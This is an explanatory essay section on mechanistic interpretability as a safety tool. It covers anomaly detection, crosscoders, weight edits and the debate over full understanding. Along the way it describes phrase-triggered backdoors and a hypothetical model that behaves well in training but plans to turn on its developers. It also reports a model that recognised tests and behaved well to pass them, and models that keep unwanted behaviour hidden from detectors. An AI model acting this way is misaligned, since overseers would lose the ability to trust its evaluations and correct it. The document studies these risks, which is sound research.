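A model needs some representation of deception to summarise a detective novel or warn someone about a scam, so a safety test should not require that it has no deception feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which describes Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for deception, power-seeking, flattery, unsafe code and dangerous information. Changing these features affected the model's outputs in the expected ways, but the paper does not treat their existence as evidence that the model is dangerous. It matters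 more when the features are active and which circuits they belong to. It would be useful to show that no deception feature influences what the model tells its users, but researchers would need to know the connections as well as the features to do so.

The list would have to be complete, because any mechanism it left out could be dangerous. Analyses are most likely to miss rare mechanisms, and a dangerous one may be very rare. For example, an attacker can train a backdoor into a model, so that it misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears.

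The labels would also have to be right. If 99.9% of the labels on a list of 10,000 parts are correct, about ten are wrong, and the people checking the list don't know which ten. Current labels are much less reliable than that.

Harm can also come from a combination of harmless parts. One mechanism might recall which household chemicals react violently, and another might turn facts into step-by-step instructions. A chemistry teacher would want a model to have both, but together they could produce instructions for a dangerous reaction. CeSIA's *Critiques of Interpretability* makes a similar objection to enumerative safety, arguing that risk often comes from high-level behaviour rather than single features. Nobody could check the combinations one by one, since even VPD's list for a small model allows about 10^432 different sets of 205 subcomponents, the average number in use at a time.

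Guarantees about complicated programs are possible in principle. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that programmers can formally verify advanced human-written software, including versions of the Linux kernel. But those programmers start with readable code and a precise statement of what that code must do, and nobody has an equally precise definition of deception to check a network against.

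An incomplete list is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If researchers find a mechanism that inserts security flaws into code, they have found a problem, whatever else the list leaves out. Finding no such mechanism is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Noticing when a model works differently

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a less demanding idea called mechanistic anomaly detection, in which an alarm is raised when a model produces an output for an unusual reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an imaginary AI system that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the system predicts that the cameras will show a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay where it is. If it predicts that a robber will swap the diamond for a fake, it predicts the same picture for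 a different reason. ARC wants to tell these cases apart by looking inside the system.

Researchers would start with trusted inputs, on which they are confident that the model behaves properly. Let f(x) be a number describing the output, such as how strongly the system predicts a diamond on camera, and let E[f] be its average on the trusted inputs. For a new input x*, researchers would work out how much of the difference

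f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among trusted inputs. If the average is 2, the new value is 7, and the usual mechanisms account for only 1 of the 5 extra points, something unusual produced the other 4.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the approach as similar to mechanistic interpretability but without the need for human understanding. Nobody has to know what the mechanisms do, so wrong labels would do no harm. But researchers need a definition of the "reason" for an output, and ARC did not yet have an adequate one. A list of mechanisms could supply it if we take the reason to be the set of mechanisms the output depended on.

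Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested simple versions of the idea on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names.

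The table shows the average score of all the detectors on four of the tasks. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob-like case as more unusual than a random Alice-like one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models, but on sentiment it was no better than guessing, even though both models had learned to use the faulty rule there. The population questions were an unusually hard test because the mix of right answers changed sharply between the easy and hard questions.

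One of the detectors works much like a check against a list, counting the sparse autoencoder entries that are active on a new input but never were on the trusted ones. On Llama it averaged 0.737, while a standard measure of distance between activations, which uses no dictionary, averaged 0.741. The two detectors' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so the dictionary seems to have added nothing. It may have lacked the relevant entries, because the autoencoders were trained on the original model, before it learned the faulty rules.

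Some of the detectors may have been spotting unusual text rather than unusual mechanisms. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version of the task that used only the names Alice and Bob, and Johnston and colleagues suspect that the detectors could tell the answer from those names.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use, because harmless inputs can also need unusual mechanisms. Suppose each input uses one mechanism, and use frequencies follow the quanta hypothesis's power law with α = 0.34. After a million trusted inputs, about 3% of new, harmless inputs would still use a mechanism not seen before. After a billion, about 0.5% would, or some 5,000 false alarms per million inputs.

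A detector could also miss the case that worries ARC most, in which a model behaves well during training only because it plans to turn on its developers later. ARC expects the good and bad behaviour to involve the same parts of the model, so recording which parts are active would not be enough to tell them apart. ARC hopes that those parts affect the output differently in the two cases. During training, the model's answers would vary with what it believes, and later they would vary with what it decides to tell people.

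### Finding what training changed

Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, for a purpose such as holding conversations. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the initial training, so it probably changes only some of the model's mechanisms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues suggest in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that studying these changes could be easier than analysing a whole model. Fine-tuning also introduces some of the behaviour that safety researchers most want to explain, such as flattering users.

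A crosscoder compares the original model with the chat model by giving them a shared dictionary. If each model had its own dictionary, differences between the dictionaries might not reflect differences between the models, because even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ. Each entry in the shared dictionary has one strength on a given input but two directions, one for each model. If the original model's direction has a length of almost zero, the entry appears to belong only to the chat model.

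With the standard training method, Minder and colleagues found 3,176 of these "chat-only" entries in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most were false differences. The standard method penalises each entry by its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, and this can go wrong in two ways:

- **Shrinking a shared feature.** If a feature is weaker in the original model, including it there may not be worth the penalty. Training then shrinks the original model's direction to zero, although the feature is present.
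- **Splitting a shared feature.** Training may replace one shared entry with a chat-only entry and an original-only entry. If every direction has length 1 and the strength is f, the shared entry costs f × (1 + 1) = 2f. The two separate entries cost f + f = 2f, so the penalty gives no reason to keep them together.

To find the false differences, the researchers took each chat-only direction, calculated the multiple of it that best explained the original model's activations, and divided that by the multiple that best explained the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

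They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active entries instead of penalising their length. Under this limit, splitting a feature uses up two of the allowed active entries instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries were genuine, and many were easy to interpret. One was active when a user stated something false, another on questions about the model's own experiences, and several on different kinds of request that the model refuses.

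The new entries also helped to explain the chat model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues fed the original model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's usual ones. They then split the 3,176 entries that looked most specific to chat into two halves and added back each half separately. Near the start of a response, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, though, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as all its entries together.

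A crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. This seriously limits its use for tracking mechanisms, because earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has.

Parameter decomposition offers a more direct way to track changes, which is to describe each update to the weights in terms of subcomponents that researchers have already found. If subcomponent 1 reads from V_1 and writes to U_1, and so on, they could write the change in a weight matrix as

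ΔW = a_1 U_1 V_1ᵀ + a_2 U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + R

Here a_1 is how much training strengthened or weakened subcomponent 1, and R is whatever the known subcomponents can't account for. A large R might be a sign that training built something new.

This is only a proposal, and R could be large for less interesting reasons. VPD found an average of about 415 subcomponents per matrix, but even the smaller matrices contain 589,824 numbers, so adjusting 415 strengths can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. If training gave an existing subcomponent a new output, for example, most of that change could end up in R.

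### Rewriting one mechanism by hand

VPD found a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues edited it by hand, keeping its reading direction but changing its writing direction so that it raised the logit of "o". Without further training, the model began to complete emoticons as shocked faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained to change a model's behaviour. They trained adapters for the same matrix on 10 or 947 examples, to predict "o" after an emoticon's eyes and leave the model's other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and across ordinary text.

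At the same success rate in producing "o", the adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects near emoticons than the edit did, but larger ones across ordinary text. The adapter trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the edit in both cases. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the edit's side effects as about as low as those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges a performance gap.

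The task was also "cherry picked", in Bushnaq and colleagues' words. They chose it after noticing that the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that deal only with emoticons. However, this was the first editing technique they tried, and a better one might reduce the side effects. They think such edits could be useful when good training examples are hard to get or when people need to understand the change. But the edits require decomposing the model first, which takes far more computing than training an adapter on 10 examples.

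Removing an ability would probably be harder than adding an output, because near-copies could preserve it.

### The dispute over full understanding

Developers already use models' internal activity in safety audits, without anything close to a full list of mechanisms. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not perform better than this single direction, despite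 years of work on them.

Google DeepMind's team cites this case to explain why it has moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Its researchers now choose a concrete task, try the simplest methods first and judge progress by the results. They had expected detectors built from a few dictionary entries to work better on unfamiliar data, but the detectors mostly did not. The team still finds dictionaries useful for discovering things nobody knew to look for, including a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

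The Sonnet audit is good evidence that partial understanding can be enough when researchers know which behaviour they want to suppress. It provides less evidence about behaviour that nobody suspects, and the possibility of such behaviour is the main reason for wanting a complete list.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the programme altogether in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, because the field rests on a flawed assumption. The claim that it has provided no insight is too strong, since the experiment that changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento provided some. But that experiment explained the model's answer to only one prompt, and a few such successes don't show that anyone could explain a whole model.

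Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, defends full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Full understanding would be more like using a debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. Full understanding would help most when several explanations fit a model's behaviour equally well, for example when researchers suspect the model is scheming. Future AI systems may also be very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to see when it will fail.

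Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible but thinks researchers can measure their progress towards it. On their strictest tests so far, every existing method scores zero. Gao takes this as a reason to keep raising standards, although it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

According to one reply to the essay, the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of this detail, and no person could hold it all in mind. Answering even one question about a model perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that could change the answer. The same problem undermines enumerative safety. Another objection in the reply is that if researchers settle for answers that are only more reliable than those from other methods, it is unclear why they should call their work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

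Another reply in support of Gao is that partial methods can fail when they are used in training. If developers train a model until a detector stops flagging an unwanted behaviour, the model may keep the behaviour in a form the detector misses. Developers who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct that cause directly.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that the shift to practical tasks could also distort research. Looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and reviewers compare the results with those of less demanding methods that don't look inside. Work that improves a score then survives, while work that mainly improves understanding may not.
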